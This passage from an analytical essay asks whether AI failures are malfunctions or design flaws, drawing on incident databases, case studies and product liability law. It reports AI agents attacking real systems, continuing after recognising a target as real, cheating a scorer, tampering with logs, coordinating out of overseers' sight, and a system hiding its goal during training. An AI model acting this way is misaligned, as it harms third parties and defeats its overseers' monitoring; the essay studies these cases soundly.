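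The narrower usage seems better. Kenton and colleagues themselves mention that many models can do equally well on the training data, and on new data of the same kind, yet behave differently elsewhere. No finite collection of disks could exclude every wrong rule, so on the broad usage practically every trained model is misspecified, and the word is no longer useful for telling models apart. The narrower usage at least separates a team that rewarded the wrong thing from one that rewarded the right thing on unrepresentative disks.

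### Does a translation program have a specification?

So far we have assumed that somebody wrote down what the model should do. The pupils in Petricek's classroom argue over a system for which this isn't clear, the version of Google Translate that turned "Russia" into "Mordor". One pupil says that accurate translation is more of a marketing slogan than a specification.

The teacher then suggests looking at how Google fixed it. One pupil reasons that if the engineers removed some offensive text from the training data, the program was fine and had only received bad input, but if they had to change the algorithm, the designers had made a mistake. Another pupil finds it strange that the nature of an error should depend on what people did about it afterwards.

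That pupil is right, because engineers choose a repair partly for being quick or cheap. If Google had added a filter that blocks the word "Mordor", nobody would conclude that the original error was the lack of a filter. A better idea from the discussion is that training data need their own specification. If the data count only as an input, whoever collected them can't have done anything wrong, which is absurd for a system that gets nearly all of its behaviour from data.

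A pupil also says that one never knows when a specification is complete, since the inaccurate translation "Mordor" only became apparent once it had happened. This goes a little too far, because any competent translator could have told Google in advance that "Mordor" is the wrong translation of "Russia". But nobody could have listed every such error beforehand, and the managers in the missing rule variant are in much the same position.

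Petricek's class considers avoiding vague specifications by treating the tests as the specification. A program that passes every test then meets its specification by definition, and any remaining error must lie in the choice of tests. If the developers of the storage agent with the unlearned rule tested only for free space and declared those tests to be the specification, the agent would conform to it. The unlearned rule would then count as a missing one, even though the agent's weights had not changed.

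A more radical position is that trained models can't be correct or incorrect at all. Programmers write ordinary code to implement a specification, so it makes sense to ask whether they succeeded. In deep learning, engineers shape a model's behaviour mainly by selecting and cleaning its data, while the training algorithm is much the same whether the model will steer cars or sort files. On this view, nobody intended a model's particular weights to carry out any particular function, so the weights don't implement anything and people can only measure by experiment how well they work.

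This argument has some merit, because nobody can check a model's weights one by one against the written rules. *Is deep learning a new kind of programming?* observes that proving a short algorithm correct is already very different from proving a realistic compiler correct, and that complexity is an even worse problem for deep learning. But the argument shows only that we can't check how the rules became weights. The rule against deleting an only copy is about what happens to files, so an agent that deletes an only copy has broken it, whether or not the agent's weights implement any rule.

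### Comparing a model with a normal one

An inspector can judge a kettle by comparing it with the way people normally build kettles. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks whether a similar comparison is possible for AI. He starts from an account by the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artifact by three things:

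- its function
- its *operational principle*, which is how the parts work together to achieve the function
- its *normal configuration*, which is the arrangement that people commonly agree embodies this principle best

Aeroplanes and rockets both fly, for instance, but they fly on different principles.

AI systems have functions that one can state quite precisely, such as predicting credit risk from financial data. Ferrario argues that they generally lack a standard normal configuration, however. Developers can reach 90 per cent accuracy with many different models, and there is no agreed best arrangement. So an inspector who opens up a model has nothing to compare it with. (She can compare a copy's weights with the file that the developer released, which will reveal a damaged copy, but not whether the released file was any good.)

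In place of a normal configuration, Ferrario proposes a *trustworthiness profile*, which consists of a list of commitments that a system must meet and a level that measures how well it meets them. In his simplest example, the only commitment is to accuracy, and the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 below that. Two systems with the same function count as identical at a given time if they have the same commitments and the same level, even if they contain different models.

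Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy copies of the same tool for finding small fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy often and carefully. The other retrains its copy on less representative data and hardly checks the results, and that copy ends up performing worse. According to Ferrario, the two copies are no longer the same system. He regards retraining as redesign, which suggests that the second hospital is partly the designer of the tool that now misses fractures and can't put all the blame on the manufacturer.

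According to Ferrario, however, a system whose level drops far enough stops existing, and a different system takes its place. The original tool then can't be malfunctioning, because it is gone, and its successor has never done any better. One can still call the successor a poor fracture detector, since it keeps the function. But a radiologist would say that the tool *got worse*, which is difficult to express if no single tool was first good and then bad.

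The profile works better as a way to judge designs. In the unlearned rule variant, the list of commitments includes not destroying the only copy of something, and the model breaks that commitment from the day it is released. In the missing rule variant, the list doesn't include it, so the agent can destroy a whole archive without any change in its trustworthiness level. A trustworthiness profile is only as complete as its writers make it, and in this respect it is no better than a specification.

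### Two policies for one disk

Any written objective will differ somehow from what people really want. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this difference is a defect worth worrying about only if a system that fulfilled the objective as well as possible could do something unacceptable.

For example, suppose the storage agent has only two available policies. The careful policy skips files that have no other copy, and the careless policy deletes the oldest files whether or not other copies exist. If the company scored them by everything it cares about, the careful policy would get 90 and the careless one 10, and only the careful one would be acceptable. The developers might instead write one of the following three objectives, shown with invented numbers.

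| Written objective | Careful policy | Careless policy | Which policy scores highest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the company's score, plus 10 | 190 | 30 | Careful |
| 100 points if the disk ends up below 80 per cent | 100 | 100 | Both |
| The same, minus one point per minute of work | 97 | 100 | Careless |

All three objectives differ from the company's own scores. The first gets every score wrong but does no harm, because it ranks the policies in the same order. The second is defective because one of its two top-scoring policies is unacceptable, but records may not be lost. The agent might happen to choose the careful policy, or it might lack permission to delete contracts. The third is worse because the three minutes spent checking for other copies are enough to make the careless policy the only top scorer.

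Sienicki and Sienicki add that a trained model may not do what scores highest, so even the third objective doesn't guarantee a loss. A model could score 97 and spare every record because of an accident of training. A loss also doesn't prove that the objective was defective, since the model may have failed to learn a good one.

As with misfunction, the result also depends on what is on the disk. On a server that holds only backups, the careless policy loses nothing and all three objectives are harmless.

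This test is helpful, but it requires the company's real scores, or at least a list of acceptable policies. In the missing rule variant, nobody had considered the case of an only copy, so anyone who ran the test before the loss would probably have marked both policies as acceptable. The test is therefore of little help in finding an unknown omission, though it can show that a known one is dangerous.

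### Are alignment failures just bugs?

Many alignment failures are arguably a kind of bug familiar to engineers who test computer chips or self-driving cars. Either people asked for the wrong thing and the system did it, or the training data fit both what they meant and something else. Engineers have dealt with incomplete requirements for decades. For example, a team may specify how a delivery robot should move but not think about where it stops. The omission is obvious once someone has seen a robot stop at the end of a crossing and trap a person in a wheelchair.

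On this view, the remedy is also familiar. Engineers write down what they want, work out which features of a situation could matter, and test the combinations systematically. The contracts model shows why this can work. A file may or may not be an only copy, and it may or may not be in a contracts folder, which makes four combinations, but the training disks contained only two. A tester who tries all four will put an only copy in another folder and discover the fault within minutes.

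Companies that sell testing tools have a commercial interest in this comparison, because it turns alignment into a problem their products address. That's a reason to be careful with it, but the argument about the four combinations is sound no matter who makes it. It is harder to know which features to combine. Nobody would think to vary the folder name unless they suspected it mattered, and a disk has thousands of other features.

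The comparison between alignment failures and bugs is imperfect. A medical system that fails to recognise a rare disease because its training data included no cases has a bug unrelated to alignment. Gabriel and colleagues describe a possible alignment failure that doesn't behave like a bug, in which a system with an undesirable goal performs well in training so that training won't reveal the goal. Developers normally fix a bad generalisation by adding examples of the situations where it shows up, but this system hides those situations from them.

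An ordinary bug doesn't behave differently because someone is looking for it. If the storage agent spares copies only on test disks and deletes them everywhere else, the cause may still be an ordinary bug, as with the contracts folder. The test disks might all have similar names, for instance, in which case more realistic test disks would expose the problem. But if the model is recognising tests and adapting to them, it may recognise the new disks too, and developers would learn less from further passes than they think. It seems fair to treat a bug as the first hypothesis and try to rule it out, as long as nobody takes clean test results as proof that the model isn't adapting to tests.

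### Where the rule got lost

The missing rule and the unlearned rule differ in how far down the layers the rule about only copies got. In the missing rule variant, it remained an unspoken expectation. In the unlearned rule variant, it was in the written specification but not in the reward. In the contracts model, it was also in the reward, but training did not carry it into the weights. The same records disappear in all three, but the people to question about the contracts model are those who assembled its training disks.

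The classifications that policymakers use don't always make this distinction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces a taxonomy that lists design failures, implementation failures and missing safety features as separate kinds of engineering failure. The missing rule looks like a missing safety feature. But the agent that didn't learn the rule also has no working safeguard for only copies, so it seems to fit both that category and one of the others. "Missing safety feature" describes what a product lacks without identifying the layer at which it went missing.

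A rule can also be missing from the written specification and still reach the model through training. If the developers in the missing rule variant had used human raters who marked the agent down whenever it destroyed something irreplaceable, the model might have learned to spare anything that had no other copy. It would then be safer than its specification required. But if the developers later replaced the raters with an automatic measure of free space, the next version could go back to deleting irreplaceable records and conform to the specification just as well.

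## How do recent AI incidents fall under these categories?

When an AI system causes harm, regulators have to decide whether the company responsible must report it. Their definitions of a reportable incident often mention malfunctions, but in practice regulators can apply these definitions without settling what a malfunction is.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

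- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a similar list of harms, but its definition covers the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems.

Suppose the storage agent's lost records count as harm to property. The missing rule variant then falls under the OECD's definition even if the agent never malfunctioned, because its developers left out the rule and the company was using it. It probably falls under the EU's wording too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of the regulations they compare defines "incident" on its own, and in ordinary English an incident is just something that happened. So a company couldn't escape these definitions by proving that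 its agent met the specification. (The duty to report is narrower. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that the relevant article of the Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, and a storage agent might not be one.)

The OECD's wording is weak evidence for a narrow sense of "malfunction". If the word covered every harm from a bad design, the OECD would have less need to mention development separately. But "development" also covers harm that developers do while building a system, for example by collecting private data.

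It matters more for design flaws whether a definition includes near misses. The EU and OECD definitions require harm that has actually happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Imagine that an administrator sees the storage agent about to delete the only copy of a contract and stops it in time. In the failed part variant, this near miss reveals a crash on one server. In the missing rule variant, it reveals a danger on every server that runs the agent, yet neither the EU nor the OECD would count it as an incident. (The OECD does have a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to one.)

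One category of incident in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that uses deception, whatever the cause, to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Companies also have to report before they can know much about causes. The EU deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, says a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Companies will therefore often file the first official report of an incident without stating whether a part broke or the design was wrong.

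### What the datasets record

Public databases contain thousands of AI incidents, so it might be possible to count how many came from broken parts and how many from faulty designs. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compiles 9,001 incidents from three such databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. A language model labelled every incident using the database records and the news articles they cite, and a smaller model independently labelled a tenth of them. On a sample of 100 incidents, the first model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

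One label classifies an incident as *within purpose* if people were using the system for what it was evidently for, and as *misuse* if they were using it in some other way or to cause harm. The label does not depend on whether the system worked. Harm from a system's errors, biases or design counts as within purpose, so the three variants of the storage agent would receive the same label.

The labels for types of risk, which come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, don't separate the variants either. The coding rules give an agent that deletes files as an example of "lack of capability or robustness". One could perhaps assign it instead to the type that covers systems pursuing an objective against their operators' intent. But the repository puts both types in the same domain, so unreliability and something close to loss of control fall under one heading.

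The dataset gives a rough idea of how often people use AI to do harm on purpose. About 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents are in the domain of malicious actors and misuse, compared with 13 per cent for system safety, failures and limitations.

The study mainly reports whether companies had warned their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with companies' US financial filings from before and after them. In half of these cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of "system failures" but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The "system failures" group covers more than broken components, since it also includes false statements by chatbots and attacks on AI systems, many of which exploit a weakness in the design.

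How well an incident can be classified depends on how it was reported. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. A sensor might have failed, or the designers might never have considered aerosol cans. The coders classifying the incident couldn't identify who made the machine. When researchers tested speech recognition systems from five companies, the systems got an average of 35 words in 100 wrong for black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The researchers traced the gap to the systems' underlying acoustic models. This is clearly a design flaw, but its label in the dataset is "unequal performance across groups".

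de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, are more ambitious and try to trace harm back to design choices. They started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, of which 286 had happened at work, and could match 214 of those to particular tasks, such as researching case law. They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like for each task they knew well. The survey used twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable.

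A language model then read the news reports and checked each task for mismatches, where the system showed the opposite of a trait that workers preferred. A mismatch counted as a cause if the model judged that the incident would not have happened without it. By this test, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84 per cent. In the legal cases, for instance, lawyers wanted practical tools, but the tools were often "imaginative" and made up court decisions.

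The study attributes a mismatch to developers if the developers in the survey preferred the trait that workers didn't want. This was true of 293 of the 378 mismatches between a system and a task. (The paper gives the share as 74 per cent, although 293 out of 378 is nearly 78 per cent.)

These results don't show that most workplace incidents come from design flaws, because a component failure would also count as a mismatch. The most common mismatch was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", and one can imagine a more precise system avoiding almost any error. Suppose a legal research tool loses its connection to a database of cases and invents some instead. News reports will describe the same behaviour as if the tool were badly designed, and the tool would not have invented the cases if it had been practical.

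The attribution to developers is also shaky, because it rests on a survey of developers who answered questions about the task in general and hadn't built the systems in the incidents. Two incidents with the same task and traits therefore get the same attribution, whatever happened inside the systems. The method would attribute all three variants of the storage agent to developers, or none of them. The survey is better evidence for the more modest claim that people who build AI systems often want different things from the people who use them, which is one way a rule can be left out of a specification.

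Investigators can tell a component failure from a design flaw only if they know what the design required and whether other copies would have done the same, and news reports seldom include either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and share them with investigators on request. The AI Incident Database hosts one classification scheme that covers technical causes and marks each as known or potential, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any such scheme to the whole database.

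Counting repeated incidents might help distinguish design flaws from malfunctions, since a fault that appears in many copies of a system is probably in the design. But there is no agreed way to count them. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two cases that became known in July 2026 offer much better evidence, because investigators could read what the models wrote while working.

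In the first case, Anthropic and an outside company, Irregular, were testing how well Claude models could break into computers. Each test used a fictional network, and the model had to find a piece of secret text on another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected.

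| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| What the model did | Obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data | Published malicious software, which 15 real systems ran | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Did its reasoning identify the target as real? | Eventually, in all four runs | It considered the possibility and rejected it | Yes, late in the run |
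| Did it stop for that reason? | No | No | Yes |

On Baker's account, the test environment malfunctioned because it was supposed to keep the model inside and didn't. Someone had set up the machines wrongly, much as an installer might fit a water heater's seal badly. This isn't quite a component failure, because no part had worked and then stopped. Still, the environment departed from its design, and correcting the configuration would have closed the model's way out.

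The instructions were also flawed because they set no limits on where the model could look for the secret text. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The omission would have been harmless in a sealed environment, which may be why nobody noticed it.

Anthropic judges the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the equipment around the model. There is a good case for this. The prompt gave the models false information about where they were. Tests of this kind often include realistic details, so a target can look real without being real. The task was to attack another system, and Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off the filters and monitoring it uses for released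 models, which it believes would have blocked the attacks.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from late in the Opus 4.7 runs. In all four, the model eventually identified the target in its written reasoning as a real company's system, and it continued the attack. Anthropic explains that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but its description mentions this rationalisation in only two of the four runs. The models still had their safety training, and Anthropic writes that it most wants a model to recognise a real target and stop without prompting. If Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 to do that, the model failed to learn the rule. If Anthropic had never considered the situation, the rule was missing from the training as well as from the prompt.

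Mythos 5 is a harder case. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. The prompt had encouraged this false belief. Anthropic still concedes that the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and plans more training in this area.

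Four runs of one test ended similarly for Opus 4.7, which suggests a tendency of the model rather than a fluke. But Anthropic doesn't report how many other runs of that test stayed inside the simulation, and there is only one run for each of the other models. The newest model was the only one to stop after identifying its target as real. Anthropic considers this encouraging but cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

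Anthropic's classification seems a fair explanation of how the models got onto the internet, but a much less convincing explanation of why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic began its review because agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board OpenAI had not approved. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the report and spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

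Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Within four hours, agents had developed a universal method of cheating on ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. Agents then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the report by the company noze. METR judged that the apparent motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

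Anthropic's models used a path that someone had left open, but OpenAI's models, by Anthropic's account, escaped their environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A vulnerability is normally in every copy of the software, so this looks like a design flaw in the barrier. Someone who checked the environment against its plan might have found nothing wrong.

One could also blame the test for the agents' behaviour. A test of hacking skill requires attacks, so an agent that looks for weaknesses everywhere is doing roughly what the test is meant to measure. On this view, the models did the task they were given, and OpenAI should have built a stronger barrier.

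This defence doesn't explain why the agents focused on the scorer. Tests of hacking skill aren't meant to measure whether an agent can falsify its own result. Falsifying it is specification gaming, and a crashed component wouldn't explain why hundreds of agents did it for days. Training is a more likely cause. For example, if earlier tasks rewarded results that a model could fake, training would have strengthened the habit of faking them.

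That is still a guess. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask, among other things, whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. Finding such a training run would be the best evidence of a design flaw in the models. Without it, the main evidence is the number of agents that behaved in the same way.

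Comments on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quote a case in which one agent called another's actions malicious and declined to take part. Every copy could still have had the same fault, with some never acting on it, because copies of a trained model choose their words partly at random and these agents had also been reading different messages. An agent that finds a working cheat on a message board is in a different situation from one that has to invent it. The agents also may not have been copies of one model, since OpenAI's disclosure concerned several models.

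The agents' motive is less certain than the fact that they got out, because investigators had to reconstruct it from transcripts. The investigation covered more than a thousand agents in only six days, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. One commenter on LessWrong also criticises OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms of access. None of this suggests that the conclusion about the scorer is wrong.

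### Two faults in one incident

A single incident can involve both a component failure and a design flaw, as may have happened with the Rinnai wall furnaces. The failed part variant would be another example if the crash were not assumed to be its only fault. The design would then also be at fault for letting the agent delete files while the marking service was down, and neither fault alone would have destroyed the records.

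The Opus 4.7 incident had a similar structure, if a badly configured machine counts as a component failure. The real company would have been safe if the environment had been sealed, and probably also if the prompt had ruled out other networks. It would have suffered less if the model had stopped once it identified the system as real. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, seems to combine a design flaw in the barrier with another in the models, and perhaps no part was broken.

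Ezell and colleagues expect most agent incidents to have several causes. In their framework, choices made during development make an agent prone to failure, conditions at the time trigger the failure, and the agent then makes an error in its processing. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions that cause an agent to send someone's private information to a stranger. Both the page and the developer's failure to filter the agent's inputs would be causes.

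They also admit that their categories overlap. A reward function is part of the system, but it also expresses the task, so a bad one could belong to either category. They advise choosing whichever category best helps to identify a repair. That is sensible for engineers who want to prevent future incidents, but less suitable for deciding what went wrong in a past one, because people could choose a repair for being quick or cheap, as with Google Translate.

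Classifying one artifact at a time works better. The environment, the instructions and the model each have their own function and design, and a fault in one doesn't excuse faults in the others. A dataset that allows only one type of risk per incident can't record these faults separately. Under the rules of Allmendinger and colleagues, a coder would have to classify the Hugging Face attack as either systems acting against their operators' intent or harm from several agents interacting, although it was plainly both.

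The choice of artifact also affects how an incident sounds. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the agents in both cases as having exceeded their "intended operational boundaries", which is accurate but draws attention to the agents. In Anthropic's tests, the network didn't enforce the boundary and the prompt didn't state it as a rule. Until the models found evidence that their targets were real, the boundary existed mainly in the minds of the people running the tests. Anthropic's phrase, "operational failure", draws attention to the equipment instead. A company has an obvious reason to prefer that description, since it can quickly reconfigure a test environment, while its customers may already be using the model.

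## Who is to blame, and who is liable, when the system met its specification?

A developer whose system met its specification can truthfully tell the customer that it delivered what the customer ordered. That is a good defense if the customer wrote the specification and nobody else got hurt. It is much weaker if the developer wrote the specification, and it rarely works in product liability law.

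### Blame for a faulty design

Floridi and colleagues attribute errors of design only to the system's producer, and they think almost every software fault is an error of design. Together, these claims seem to make the producer answerable for everything that goes wrong except broken hardware. De Haas and Houkes point out that software engineers would then have more extensive responsibilities than people who make other artifacts. Programmers would have no equivalent of the bad batch of steel that a carmaker can sometimes blame.

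De Haas and Houkes reject this conclusion because they deny that engineers completely control what a machine does. The announcement of their paper concludes that there is generally no single, clear answer to who could have anticipated a failure. Even if that is true, somebody may still have been able to anticipate it. At Knight Capital, the people who reused the old switch could have anticipated trouble on any server that still had the old routine, and the people who installed the update could have checked every server. Either group could have prevented the loss, which makes it hard to name one culprit but doesn't clear either group.

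A fault can lie in a design without anyone deserving blame for it. Suppose an engineer uses a glue that every textbook recommends, and years later the glue turns out to decay. Her joint was badly designed, but nobody would blame her. So one can accept that nearly all software faults are design errors without blaming engineers for nearly all of them.

"The producer" is usually several people, too. In the missing rule variant, suppose a manager writes the specification and leaves out the rule, a programmer builds the agent to it, and an administrator deploys it with permission to delete files. The programmer can say that he built what the manager asked for, which is a good excuse if he had no reason to notice the omission. But he knows better than anyone that the agent never checks for other copies. If he noticed the danger and kept quiet, he shares the blame. If he raised it and the manager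 overruled him, most of the blame is hers. The administrator may know less about the agent than the other two, but he may also know the disks best, and he could have kept backups or tried the agent first on a disk of expendable files.

How much each of them deserves blame depends on what they could have foreseen, and that depends on how one describes the harm. Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete a particular supplier's contract on a particular Tuesday. Anyone could have foreseen that software sometimes goes wrong. The first description is so narrow that it would excuse everyone, and the second is so broad that it would excuse no one. A sensible description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Some old files have no other copy" suggests checking for copies before deleting, and the manager and the programmer could both have thought of it. (Even "something may go wrong"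 suggests keeping backups, which would have saved the records.)

Makers are usually more to blame for a flaw they knew about and accepted than for one they overlooked. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court reviewed evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

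Accepting a known risk isn't always wrong, however, since every car could be made safer at twice the price. It depends on how much the precaution would have cost, who bears the risk and whether they know about it. A company may reasonably accept that its agent could lose a few of the company's own unimportant files, but it can't accept the same risk to its customers' family photographs on their behalf, at least not without telling them.

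### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that come from its experience, and its makers and operators can't fully predict or control these rules.
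3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for some of the things it does.

Matthias thought that people would have to either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

The second step is doubtful for the unlearned rule variant. The developers couldn't read the rule in the model's weights, but they could have put a file with no other copy on a test disk and watched what happened. They also knew they had rewarded only free space. A better example for Matthias is the model that was trained to spare files that had no other copy but learned to spare the contracts folder instead. Its developers rewarded the right thing, and they would have found the fault only if they had thought to move such a file to a different folder.

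The main reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for releasing a machine even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, and that is part of why releasing it is wrong. Likewise, a developer who can't predict what a model will delete has a reason not to let it delete anything. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, because people decide which machines to accept and whom to hold accountable for them.

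This reply works well when releasing the machine was reckless or careless, but less well when the developers tested thoroughly, found nothing, told users about the remaining risk and had good reasons for going ahead. If the agent then destroys someone's records, the developers are responsible for taking a risk, but it was a reasonable one, and there may be nobody to blame for the loss. The same is true when a careful drug company sells a good medicine that harms a few patients in a way no trial could have revealed.

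Those patients may still need money for their treatment, and it would be odd to refuse them because everyone had behaved well. Product liability law partly solves this by separating payment from blame. Under *strict liability*, a maker must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was not careless. But the injured person must show that the product was defective, so whether it met its specification can matter again.

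### Two kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the product liability part of the Restatement (Third) of Torts in 1998. The Restatement doesn't bind courts by itself, but many American courts rely on it. Under its rules, any departure from a product's intended design is a manufacturing defect, so a buyer injured by a water heater with a cracked seal doesn't have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless.

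Under the Restatement, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Meeting the specification is a strong defense against a claim of manufacturing defect, but it is no defense against a claim of design defect, because the plaintiff is challenging the specification or the plan for meeting it.

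The alternative-design test resembles Floridi and colleagues' condition that a comparable type could do the same job without the harm, but it is more practical. The alternative only has to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. The risk must have been foreseeable, which the philosophers' definition doesn't require. The alternative must have been feasible when the maker sold the product, but it need not have been on the market, and the plaintiff doesn't have to build a prototype. This is a reasonable compromise between requiring only that a safer design be possible in principle and requiring that one already be on sale.

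The Restatement also partly covers products that have no safer design. Its commentary allows a court to find some designs, such as an exploding cigar, so dangerous and so nearly useless that they are defective even without a safer alternative. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers, so a car that endangered only pedestrians could be defective even though its driver had no selfish reason to avoid it.

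Under the older *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement (Third) treats such expectations as only one factor, but some states give them more weight. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that the product failed this test in a foreseeable use. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and then the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's highest court declined in 2015 to make plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative design. These state rules matter for AI because the two best-known lawsuits against chatbot makers began in California and Florida.

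In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the consumer expectations test for cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Most people have no idea how a language model produces its words, so a chatbot maker can argue that the test doesn't apply. But people don't need to understand how a chatbot works to expect that it won't encourage a child to die, just as they expect brakes to stop a car without knowing how brakes work.

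A plaintiff can sometimes prove a defect without knowing what was wrong. Under the Restatement, a court may infer a defect if the accident was a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and wasn't caused solely by something else. In one of its illustrations, the seat of a nearly new car suddenly collapses backwards at a red light, causing the driver to hit the accelerator. She doesn't have to show whether the seat was badly made or badly designed, and the court can award damages without deciding which it was.

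The inference is most useful when a product plainly fails to do its job, as the seat did. It is less useful for a chatbot that writes a fluent and harmful answer, because producing fluent answers is its job. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI over the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, her complaint claims that the chatbot either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or "was never properly designed to recognize the threat". If a court required her to choose between these explanations, she would need evidence from inside OpenAI about what the chatbot's safeguards were supposed to do and whether they were running.

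### The lawsuits against chatbot makers

A court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product before it can decide whether it is defective. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods and excludes services. Software fits this definition badly, especially when people use it over the internet and never own a copy.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test case. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character had encouraged him to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed her design-defect claim to go ahead.

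Lawyers have described that ruling differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says it explicitly rejected the defendants' categorical argument about software, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it left open whether the chatbot was a product. Both descriptions are partly right. Conway treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. She was deciding only whether the case could continue if Garcia's allegations were true, so nobody had yet proved that the app was defective.

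The parties settled before anyone ruled on which design would have been safe enough. A court filing of 7 January 2026 shows an agreement with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms are not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. Other families can cite Conway's ruling, but it contains no finding on that design question.

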